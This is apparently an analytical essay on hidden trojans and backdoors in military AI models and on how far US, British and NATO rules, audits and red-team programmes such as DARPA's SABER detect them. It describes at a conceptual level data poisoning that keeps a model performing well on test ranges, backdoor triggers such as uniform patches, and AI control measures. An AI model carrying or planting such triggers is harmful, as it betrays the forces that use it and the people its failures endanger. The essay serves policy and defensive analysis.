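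In **operational testing**, soldiers next try the drone in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The team playing the enemy might hide among trees, which would expose a classifier that relied on sand. It might also sew on patches, but if a trojan's trigger were one of 10,000 plausible patch designs and the team tried 200, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of including the right one.

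The directive also requires repeated cyber tests of the weapon. A red team might discover that an intruder could replace the weights file, and the Army could then close that route, but this would not reveal whether somebody had already used it.

**Authorization to operate.** Before the drone's software runs on a military network, an official must formally accept the remaining security risk, normally after reviewing evidence about access controls, encryption, known software flaws and similar matters. The department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide adapts this process to AI. The official could ask for a trojan scan as part of the evidence, but the signature shows that someone has accepted the risk, not that the model has been found clean.

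The department is trying to speed up this step. In a memo of 28 September 2026 about systems that shoot down drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse test results from other services and grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Both requirements make sense for ordinary faults, because a second identical test rarely adds much. But tests are likely to indicate low risk even when a model contains a trojan, and if one service's tests miss it, every service that reuses the results will miss it too.

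**Monitoring.** Once the drone is in service, the Army must watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. It must also test any software change to confirm that critical safety features still work. Monitoring has an advantage over all the earlier stages because the enemy now supplies the trigger. If the drone stores its pictures and an analyst reviews its mistakes, the analyst might notice that the missed soldiers all wore the same patch, but only after the trojan has worked at least once.

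### The threats that Congress named

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains the first American provisions to deal at length with the security of military AI.

The broadest is section 1512. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to put in place a single policy for the cybersecurity of its AI. The policy has to cover seven threats by name:

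- model serialization attacks, in which malicious code hidden in a model's file runs when someone opens it
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions placed in text that the model reads
- model extraction, or copying a model by questioning it many times
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules
- supply chain attacks

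The words "trojan" and "backdoor" do not appear, but a planted trojan would fall under tampering or a supply chain attack. The policy must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". This is the closest the act comes to requiring a search for trojans. Even so, a policy could satisfy it with checksums and access logs, which would protect a model from later changes but would not reveal a trojan already in the model when the supplier delivered it.

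Section 1512 also ordered a review of the department's existing AI security, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and assess the risks of the AI that staff use, with or without permission. It must cover models from companies based in, or operating from, foreign countries of concern.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a security framework and then write it into contracts with companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI. The framework has to address data poisoning, insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, accidental exposure and theft. Its strictest requirements should give about as much protection as the government gives its own national security systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization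 Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute covers it in section 1513.

The rules define what contractors must protect broadly, covering model weights, source code, training data and the software used to judge whether a model is trustworthy. Protecting that software matters because an attacker who could alter a trojan detector could get even a poorly hidden trojan past it.

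Section 1513 is still mainly about contractors' security practices. A contractor that guarded its data, screened its staff and reported incidents could meet such a framework without anyone testing the model for trojans. The section also doesn't give the department a right to inspect the model's weights, although officials could add one to the contract clauses. In the blind audit of a model with a hidden objective, only the team without access to the weights failed, so a clause granting access might do more for trojan detection than several on network security.

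Congress also told the department to weigh the national security benefits of any requirements against the harm of slowing AI development before imposing them. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, and cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They think Congress will have to press for a serious comparison of the two.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reads sections 1512 and 1513 as a defence against people who deliberately build a misaligned model or poison its data so that a trigger makes it misbehave. Apollo evaluates AI models for such behaviour, so it stands to benefit from a broad reading, though the wording supports one. Apollo also proposes that test plans set acceptable failure rates in advance for officials to compare with the results. This would catch misbehaviour that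 appears during tests, but it would miss a trojan that stays dormant.

### Banned countries, red teams and spies

Section 1532 requires a check on where AI comes from. According to the Congressional Research Service, it forbids the department to buy or use AI from DeepSeek, from the related Chinese company High Flyer, or more generally from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Section 6604 requires separate guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

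A ban is easy to apply and does not require knowing how trojans work. The Chinese government could pressure a Chinese company to plant one, and a buyer has no reliable way to show that the company did not. The waiver for evaluation is also wise, because American testers need to study foreign models to know what they might encounter.

But an origin check does little against most of the ways a trojan can enter. An attacker abroad can post poisoned text that an American developer then collects, or recruit one of the developer's employees. A contractor in Virginia might also start from a Chinese base model, and an official would have to see the development records to know. DeepSeek-R1 still shows the value of caution. It wrote insecure code for customers in Tibet, probably as a side effect of training, and a ban would have kept the model out whatever the cause.

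Congress asked most directly for model checks in Section 1533. It creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department already uses, and guidelines for those it may buy. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, and documents on how a model was developed. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

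Congress left the content of the tests to the team. Basumallik and colleagues think this is sensible because AI keeps changing and a law is hard to change, but they object that phrases such as "governance structures" are too vague for Congress to judge progress. The method is due by June 2027, and the assessments of major systems by January 2028. A model fielded on the day the act became law could be in use for two years before its first assessment.

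Congress also defined a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research and testing. Maven and GenAI.mil easily exceed that number, but the soldier classifier might not. If 200 drone crews used it, it might not require an assessment even though its mistakes could kill people, while a chatbot that 600 clerks used to draft memos would require one. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

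Section 1507 bars the defence secretary from closing certain red teams and cyber assessment groups that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. The provision does not require these teams to test AI, but it keeps in place people who know how to think like an attacker and could learn to look for trojans faster than a new office could become effective.

Section 6601 contains the most direct reference to hostile states. Under it, the head of the National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting AI from hostile states that might steal or sabotage it, and must identify weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The word "sabotage" describes trojans better than most of the terms in section 1512. But a supplier can ignore the guidance unless a contract makes it binding.

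The table sorts the main American rules by the kind of check they require.

| Rule | Main kind of check | Does it require a model check? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Model, as part of a weapon | Yes, mostly of behaviour in tests |
| Section 1512 | Practice | The policy must include testing standards, with no method named |
| Section 1513 | Practice | Not explicitly |
| Section 1532 | Origin | No |
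| Section 1533 | Model | Yes, for major systems by January 2028, with methods left to the team |
| Section 1507 | None, but it preserves red teams | No |
| Section 6601 | Practice, through guidance | No |

This caution about methods is defensible. If Congress had required a trojan scan for every model, officials would have had to use detectors that still miss some trojans and raise many false alarms, and suppliers could have presented a clean scan as proof of safety. Still, a compulsory scan would catch crude trojans and force suppliers to hand over the weights, which is a good argument for requiring one as long as nobody treats a pass as a guarantee.

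### What the department has delivered

The main deadlines for 2026 had passed by early October. The assessment team was due by 1 June, the security policy under section 1512 and the department's update to Congress on section 1513 by 16 June, and the report on existing security by 31 August.

Public sources do not show whether the department met them. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because the reports and updates go to congressional committees and the act does not require the department to publish the policy. Basumallik and colleagues made the same point about a committee on advanced AI that the act also required. As of 30 June, three months after the committee was due, they could find no public sign that it existed, but they noted that the department did not have to announce it.

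The framework under section 1513 has no deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) points out that CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework took as long, its contract clauses would arrive in about 2031. It may well be quicker, since Congress told the department to build on CMMC and other existing schemes. For now, a contractor that signs an agreement doesn't face these requirements.

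The department has issued one relevant set of rules in the meantime. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and that it took effect on 8 September. The instruction covers only the use of AI to write software, so it is much narrower than the policy Congress ordered.

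The Pentagon CIO's rules take a good approach to AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat this code as unverified input and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. If a trojan in a coding assistant inserted a flaw, a reviewer could catch the flaw without knowing about the trojan. But reviewers can miss subtle flaws, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

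Development teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant data sets they use. This record resembles a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components for the buyer. If someone discovered a trojan in one version of a coding assistant, the department could use the record to find software written with the help of that version. The instruction also limits developers of proprietary software to AI services that meet the requirements in the tailoring guide and have formal security approval.

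The same approach is harder to apply to the soldier classifier, because a drone crew may have only seconds to judge whether a figure on a screen is a soldier, while a programmer can read a suspicious line of code before it goes into use.

### Orders to buy faster

The White House memorandum of June 2026 placed competing demands on the department. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, it created a duty to test AI systems for security and reliability. It also gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They note that it's unclear how these revisions fit with the guidelines that the section 1533 team has until 2027 to write.

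Buying from several suppliers limits the damage a trojan can do. If 1,000 drones are split evenly among four unrelated models, a trojan in one model disables 250 drones at most. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which could reduce the number of suppliers. Different suppliers' models may also be related, since companies train on much the same public text.

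In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that a rapid update to Directive 3000.09 could put American and allied personnel at risk. He asked how the department would offset any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. For a system like the classifier, ordinary accuracy tests can run overnight on a large computer, but careful attempts to reconstruct a trigger, or to study where the training data came from, take specialists and time. A manager under pressure to shorten testing might therefore drop them first.

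### What Congress proposed for 2027

In May 2026, a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee print, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed filling some of the gaps while also speeding up procurement.

Its section 1501 would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Contractors and military staff could report in good faith without punishment, and investigators would get timely access to logs and information about the model. A vulnerability would be an exploitable weakness that could, for example, "compromise system integrity", whether or not anyone planted it. Investigators would therefore not have to determine whether a weakness was planted, which they often can't do.

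Such a programme could find trojans that no single unit would notice. If the patch fooled one drone in each of ten brigades, each brigade would probably record an ordinary error. An analyst who had all ten pictures might see that the soldiers wore the same patch. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that its corrections were in place before it continued to use the system. Confirming that the corrections had worked would be much harder, because nobody can measure what remains of a trojan without knowing its trigger.

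Section 1512 of the print would set up a framework for putting new AI on the department's shared platforms, with the goal of having a system running within 30 days of its public release. The framework would include adversarial testing and supply chain assessments, and it would have to comply with existing test rules. The department would also have to integrate it with the security policy and contractor framework that sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act require. Thirty days is enough for a standard set of tests and an automatic scan, but it is a short time to investigate the thousands of false alarms a scanner could produce across many models, or to negotiate with a supplier for its training records.

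The print would also give the department a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies, and would extend them to AI that recommends targets or helps to choose weapons. The directive covers only weapons, so its testing rules don't clearly apply to Maven, which helps people to choose targets but doesn't fire at them. That gap is significant after the school strike in Minab. The update would require operational tests in proportion to the risk, ways to trace and audit decisions, and procedures for fielding a system rapidly after changes to its model or data, when a new trojan could enter.

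No final act had emerged by early October, so it is too soon to say which provisions will survive. Basumallik and colleagues found in July that the House and Senate versions still included provisions on AI incident and vulnerability reporting, and that the House version kept the one-year deadline for the directive. The Senate version sets much more detailed rules for autonomous weapons but does not directly address the existing waiver. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes another Senate proposal, for a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own authority over operational testing. The commanders who wanted the drones would then also be in charge of testing them, which is not ideal for finding faults.

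### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, "Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence", which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI across defence, from office assistants to targeting models. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must identify and manage risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

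This makes responsibility for a model that isn't part of a weapon clearer than it is in the American system. But JSP 936 mainly sets out duties. It requires teams to show that an AI system is dependable and lets them choose suitable tests. A British team could include a trojan scan in its evidence, and a sceptical senior officer could insist on one, but whether either does depends largely on whether they know about trojans.

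NATO has less power over procurement, since its members buy most of their own equipment. Its 2021 AI strategy committed them to six principles for responsible use, including reliability, traceability and governability, which closely match the American ones. The revised strategy of 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI. A shared network could be especially useful for detecting trojans, because a small country that can't easily afford its own specialists could use a larger country's results. However, the strategy does not bar members from fielding a model that nobody has scanned for trojans.

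NATO also buys some systems for itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational headquarters. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking only six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system. Officers from more than 30 countries may now use the software under widely differing national rules, and most of them will have to rely on checks done by others.

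## What audits and field tests show about practice

The American rules on AI in weapons are public, but outsiders rarely see how testers apply them because many of the results are secret. The frankest public account is *SABER*, a web page about a research programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA writes that testers still have only a limited ability to check military AI systems in service for weaknesses an enemy could exploit, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

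In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a program to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled vehicles under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Glare, rain and awkward camera angles might make attacks less effective in the field, but an enemy might also make them more effective by combining techniques that researchers have only tried separately.

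### Attacking vehicles in the field

DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two planned exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. In the first exercise, a red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle crossing rough country. In the second, it tries to make small rotary-wing drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then adds tools that contractors have developed.

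The red team gets no passwords, model weights or hidden access to the sensors in advance. DARPA told bidders in its *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would also vary the team's access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the model. Comparing the results would indicate how much an enemy gains by stealing the weights, and so how much to spend on guarding them.

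Every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may hack into the vehicle to steal the model's weights, or alter them so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. In slides for bidders, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, marked eight points of attack between the vehicle's surroundings and the model's final answer. They include the sensors, the training database and the model itself. The last is to "add a backdoor trigger or adversarial patch".

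In one of DARPA's examples, which comes close to a trojan, the red team breaks into the data store that engineers use to retrain the vehicle's vision model. It poisons the data so that the model does worse in a particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges". DARPA said it would test poisoned data but did not promise that the vehicle's own team would train on it, which is realistic because a real attacker couldn't count on that either.

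SABER is less suited to finding a trojan that came with the model, because its red team plays an outside attacker who plants his own flaws. If a supplier delivered a trojaned vision model, the team would probably find the trojan only by luck, or by stealing the weights and running a detector on them. The programme also excludes generative AI, so it won't cover the models behind GenAI.mil. It does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns.

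DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

*R* = 1/(θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is the share of its normal speed that it keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and the attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 16, making *P* 0.8. *R* is then about 1.67. DARPA's goal is to raise *R* by 40 per cent over the baseline by the end of each exercise. Here, the red team could do that by slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h, or by roughly halving the time and cost of the same weak attack. A higher *R* would therefore mean that the red team was more efficient, but not necessarily that the vehicle was more vulnerable.

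DARPA had planned to start in November 2025. The government contracts database HigherGov (2026) lists the defence company BAE Systems as one of 51 bidders, with a contract running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives the contract's value as $3.9 million. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award in May for work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

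No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation followed by the two nine-month exercises. Counting from February 2026, the first exercise would end in about February 2027 and the second in about November 2027. The public may learn little even then, because participants need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish.

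A bidder's question to DARPA assumed that SABER's first target would be a vehicle from RACER, an older DARPA programme for off-road driving, and the agency's answer did not correct the assumption. RACER was wrapping up in January 2026, and companies that grew out of it were already selling the technology, as Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*. In October, four RACER vehicles searched for targets autonomously at Fort Knox in Kentucky, and the test ended with a simulated rocket hitting a target about 275 metres away. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* adds that a human operator had to approve the shot and that soldiers would join another test in December. If SABER's target is a RACER vehicle, soldiers will be trying out the vehicles before the red team has finished attacking them.

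### How programmes reacted to earlier red teams

The Pentagon has much more experience testing weapons against ordinary hacking, and that record is a useful baseline. In October 2018, GAO reviewed the department's cyber tests of weapons in development between 2012 and 2017. Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons, mostly with simple tools. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

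Programme officials often did not accept the results. Several told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some tests as unrealistic. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier test had found.

Taking control of a weapon is about the strongest evidence a tester can offer, and these officials rejected it. A trojan scan usually produces far weaker evidence, such as a score above a threshold, and if trojans are rare, most alarms will be false. An official who dismisses a stolen password could easily dismiss such a score too. A scanner that recovers a working trigger would be more persuasive, because the tester could add the trigger patch to a photograph of a soldier and show the official that the model's answer changes.

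The 2018 findings showed that competent attackers could break into many weapons, but not how often any enemy had done so. GAO also thought that the department knew of only a fraction of its vulnerabilities, because some programmes had not been tested and the tests did not cover every threat. SABER will test a much smaller sample of two vehicles. If its attacks work on both, the share of similar systems open to attack could still be as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that figure assumes that DARPA chose the vehicles at random, which it did not.

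### What auditors have found about AI

Auditors have spent more time on how the Pentagon buys AI than on whether the AI is secure. In June 2023, GAO found that many parts of the department were acquiring or using AI without department-wide guidance on how to buy it, Inside Defense reported. The number of systems is also uncertain, and testers cannot check a model they don't know about. A first inventory, which GAO described in 2022, listed 685 AI projects but left out classified ones.

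GAO has since published a closer look at 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department and three civilian agencies. It recommended that all four agencies systematically collect and share lessons from such purchases, and they agreed. Officials told GAO they had difficulty, among other things, finding experts, agreeing on rights to data and intellectual property, and testing early and continuously. The first two difficulties matter directly for trojans, because a buyer that lacks experts may not think to ask for a model's weights, and one that does ask may not get them if it lacks the rights.

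GAO has also criticised weapons testing in general, finding that Army, Navy and Air Force rules mostly did not reflect leading companies' methods, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO wanted testers to help plan a purchase from the start and to test repeatedly as the design changes. The Defense Department accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Testers who join early could insist on access to a model's weights and training records before anyone signs a contract.

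In a 2026 audit of the data behind AI, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined Advana, which gathers data from 437 financial and non-financial systems for analysis. MeriTalk reports that the chief digital and AI office had failed to put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. The same office is responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. An older audit concluded that the department's components and contractors must implement security controls around AI, according to the headline of PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards*.

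The Advana audit is good evidence of poor data controls, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone tampered with the data. Controls can be missing without anyone having changed the data, and even a full set wouldn't show that the data were clean when they arrived. Auditors compare an office's practices with the rules, and the main rules don't explicitly require a search for trojans, so an office could pass such an audit without ever having searched for them.

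Some checks on suppliers have also stalled. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, its scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. That phase was due to begin on 10 November and would have required many firms that can now assess themselves to use outside assessors. According to the Washington Examiner opinion column *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), the department wants to reduce the burden on contractors while preserving security.

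### A smaller testing office

An independent Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether new weapons work under combat conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the director's staff oversee them and report to Congress. DOT&E's latest report, the *2025 Annual Report*, calls for test ranges, policies and staff that can keep up with autonomy and AI, among other technologies. Its chapter *T&E Resources* urges the Pentagon to recruit, train and keep people with AI skills.

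The office is trying to do this with far fewer people. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop every function that the law did not require. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

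Figures for the cut differ because GAO's civilian figure covers authorised positions, as Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) sets out, while Military Times counted people on the staff.

| What the figure counts | Before | Ordered level | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian staff | 82 | 30 | 63% |
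| All staff, including military | 94 | 46 | 51% |

By September 2025 the number of authorised civilian positions had recovered to 45. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, but that still left almost four programmes per position, up from about two.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts limited how widely and how deeply the office can oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) said the testing office had lost about 74 per cent of its staff and almost 80 per cent of its budget. It cited a former Trump official's warning that the office would be too small to carry out all its legal duties. Senator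 Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it.

The department's case has some merit, since late weapons can also lead to deaths. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Some programmes left the list because they had completed testing or been cancelled, and GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. But Hegseth's approach works only if reduced testing does not itself increase operational risk. It might do so if a weapon contains a trojan, because an enemy could choose when to trigger a flaw that testers missed.

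The cuts at the testing office may have hurt AI oversight more than the totals suggest, though the evidence is mixed. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. But it also set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other parts, and people who test networks could learn to test models. GAO's interviews revealed gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, one of the methods SABER's red team will use to confuse sensors. Two months before Hegseth ordered the cuts, DARPA had named the testing office as one of the organisations that should take over SABER's methods.

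The office may never oversee some weapons. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast way to field weapons that bypasses many of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in that tier, and staff told GAO that the services might use it to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. A service might want to buy a drone with a purchased vision model this way.

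### Whether anyone scans purchased models for trojans

The best public evidence on trojan scanning is indirect. In his March 2025 slides, Bastian wrote that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist" in the department, and that it had no adequate tools for the work, no testing ground, and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. An official's public statement that something is not done is stronger evidence than a lack of public reports. But Bastian was also asking companies to help fill the gap, so he had a reason to describe it starkly.

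Bastian's statement does not rule out trojan scans, because he was talking about attacks on complete systems in the field, and an engineer can scan a model's weights at a desk. His diagram of AI security testing allowed for the "isolated" identification of vulnerabilities, so a laboratory may well have examined particular models. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "still emerging", which suggests that any scanning is experimental rather than a routine condition of purchase.

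IARPA funded trojan detectors through TrojAI, and Norwegian defence researchers have published their own detection method, but both groups tested models that they or their partners had deliberately trojaned. That differs from scanning a commercial model before accepting it, and neither SABER's published documents nor GAO's summary of weapons testing describes an armed force doing so. A British team could have run such a scan under JSP 936, but the public rules would not record it.

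Secrecy makes the lack of examples hard to interpret. The inspector general's list of reports for February 2026 includes a classified one on intelligence sharing in the Pacific, with no redacted version (DoD OIG, 2026). A report on trojans in targeting software could easily be handled the same way. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an armed force scans its models. If a force that scans would keep quiet about it nine times out of ten, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to 47 per cent.

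Armed forces have good reason to keep some details of their testing secret, because an attacker who knew which detector a buyer used could train a trojan to evade it. They could still disclose whether they scan models, how many they have scanned and how many they have rejected, without naming a system or a method. GAO did something similar in 2018 when it described what testers had achieved without identifying the weapons. This information would be particularly useful to allies who depend on each other's checks, such as the NATO officers who use Maven, because they would otherwise have to ask for it privately.

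## The case for making AI security a national-security priority, and the objections

Outsiders can find little evidence that armed forces search purchased models for trojans, but that alone does not make the search worth paying for. The case for treating AI security as a national-security priority is a chain of claims:

1. Armed forces will depend on AI.
2. Capable adversaries have a motive to tamper with it and ways to reach it.
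3. A successful attack could do severe damage in many places at once.
4. Present checks may miss it.
5. Markets will not supply enough protection.
6. Governments should therefore give AI security priority.

Banerjee and Aarne argue for the whole chain. In IARPA's final report, Reese and colleagues call the threat "real and strategic" and recommend dedicated red teams, layered defences and more research.

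An argument that depends on many claims is weaker than it looks. Someone who gives each of the first five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only a 33 per cent chance. But a one-in-three chance of a serious danger is ample reason to pay for protection if it is cheap, so the dispute is mostly about how large the danger is and how much protection costs.

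### How far armed forces will depend on AI

Banerjee and Aarne point out that the value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts grew from 254 to 657. The dollar figures are less impressive than they seem because they measure the contracts' potential value rather than actual spending. Banerjee and Aarne also overstate civilian use in their summary, where they write that more than 60 per cent of federal employees use AI every day. The survey figure in their main text is 64 per cent, which includes employees who use it several times a week.

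An army that can fight without AI can switch off its models when it suspects a flaw, so a sceptic could accept all these figures and still object that using AI is different from depending on it. But the Pentagon is making it harder to fight without AI. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department has called itself since late 2025, issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the forces to "put aside legacy approaches to combat". Under the strategy, exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a review of their funding. Soldiers who rarely practise without AI will be slower to adapt when they have to switch it off.

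### Why an enemy might choose another weapon

A trojan needs years of preparation and may never work. A jammer, which drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, works on the day it arrives, and its owner can see the drone fall. Suppose poisoned data has an even chance of succeeding at each of four steps: getting past the developer's filters, surviving later training, ending up in a model that the target army buys, and meeting its trigger at a useful moment. The plan would then work about 6 per cent of the time. Ordinary hacking or a bribed clerk might produce a result sooner.

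States have other reasons not to carry out such attacks. Banerjee and Aarne accept that a state caught attacking American companies would damage its diplomatic relations and perhaps face retaliation, and that even a well-funded intelligence service has a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws to use for break-ins. They also think attacks that simply make a model worse are unlikely at current levels of AI capability, but they argue for preparing early because of what models may do later.

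Still, attackers may try an attack that has a low chance of success if each attempt takes few resources. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 6 per cent chance of success, would have a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would be less independent, since one good filter could stop them all. Each attempt would also give the defender another chance to notice.

An enemy can use bribery or hacking to plant a trojan, so it does not have to choose between those methods and trojans. Jamming may make trojans more attractive, because armies respond to it by giving drones software that can find a target without a pilot, and an enemy can then attack the model in that software. The evidence supports planning for a few well-placed attempts by states, but it does not support the idea that trojans are an enemy's most likely method.

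### A trojan that disappears before anyone uses it

Banerjee and Aarne concede that a developer's later training might remove behaviour that an attacker planted through the public text used for pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a trojan can survive such training, but it tested only trojans planted by someone who controlled the model.

Fast replacement is another obstacle for the attacker. Hegseth's strategy calls for suppliers' newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. If an insider slipped a trojan into one release, a successor might replace that release within a few months. If a trojan had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing each month, it would have a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year.

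However, a successor model can inherit the problem. Poisoned web pages may still be online when the developer next collects data. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its loyalties this way. A drone may keep the same weights through five years in a warehouse, so the objection about retraining is much weaker for the soldier classifier than for an office assistant.

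### How much damage, and compared with what

The argument for severe damage rests mainly on shared models, because one trigger can disable every system that runs the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne add the cost of cleaning up, which they illustrate with a fictional scenario, not a forecast. In it, the developer of a coding assistant discovers a trojan in it nine months after release. By then the assistant has written nearly all new American code, and companies have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell which parts are safe. A company with a record of which model wrote which file could limit the rewriting to the files the assistant wrote.

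Closed networks and layered controls could also contain the damage. A classified network can stop a compromised model from sending secrets to its makers. The network cannot keep out a trigger that arrives through a camera, but a separate limit on where a drone may fire would still apply after the trigger appeared. Banerjee and Aarne themselves recommend such protections, which they call "AI control": using a model safely without being sure that it is uncompromised. Operators can monitor the model, restrict it to narrow tasks, isolate it from other systems, or require several independent models to agree before a serious action. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of their four approaches, the others being secure infrastructure, data audits and model audits.

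The containment objection is therefore a good argument only against spending everything on detectors. Containment itself requires spending on AI security, because someone has to build and test the controls.

A harder objection is that ordinary unreliability may kill more people than trojans. Suppose accidental faults in an army's AI kill 20 people a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an enemy triggers a trojan that kills 500. The trojan's expected toll is five deaths a year, so the army should spend on ordinary reliability first, unless the same money would prevent a much larger share of the trojan deaths than of the accidental ones. The two expected tolls would be equal if the annual chance of a triggered trojan were 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, though the public record contains many accidents and no confirmed military trojan.

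Much of the work helps against both malfunction and sabotage. An independent sensor can expose a wrong answer whatever caused it, and so can a log that lets investigators replay a failure. Trojan scanners and vetting a supplier's staff are more specific to sabotage, so the objection applies most strongly to them.

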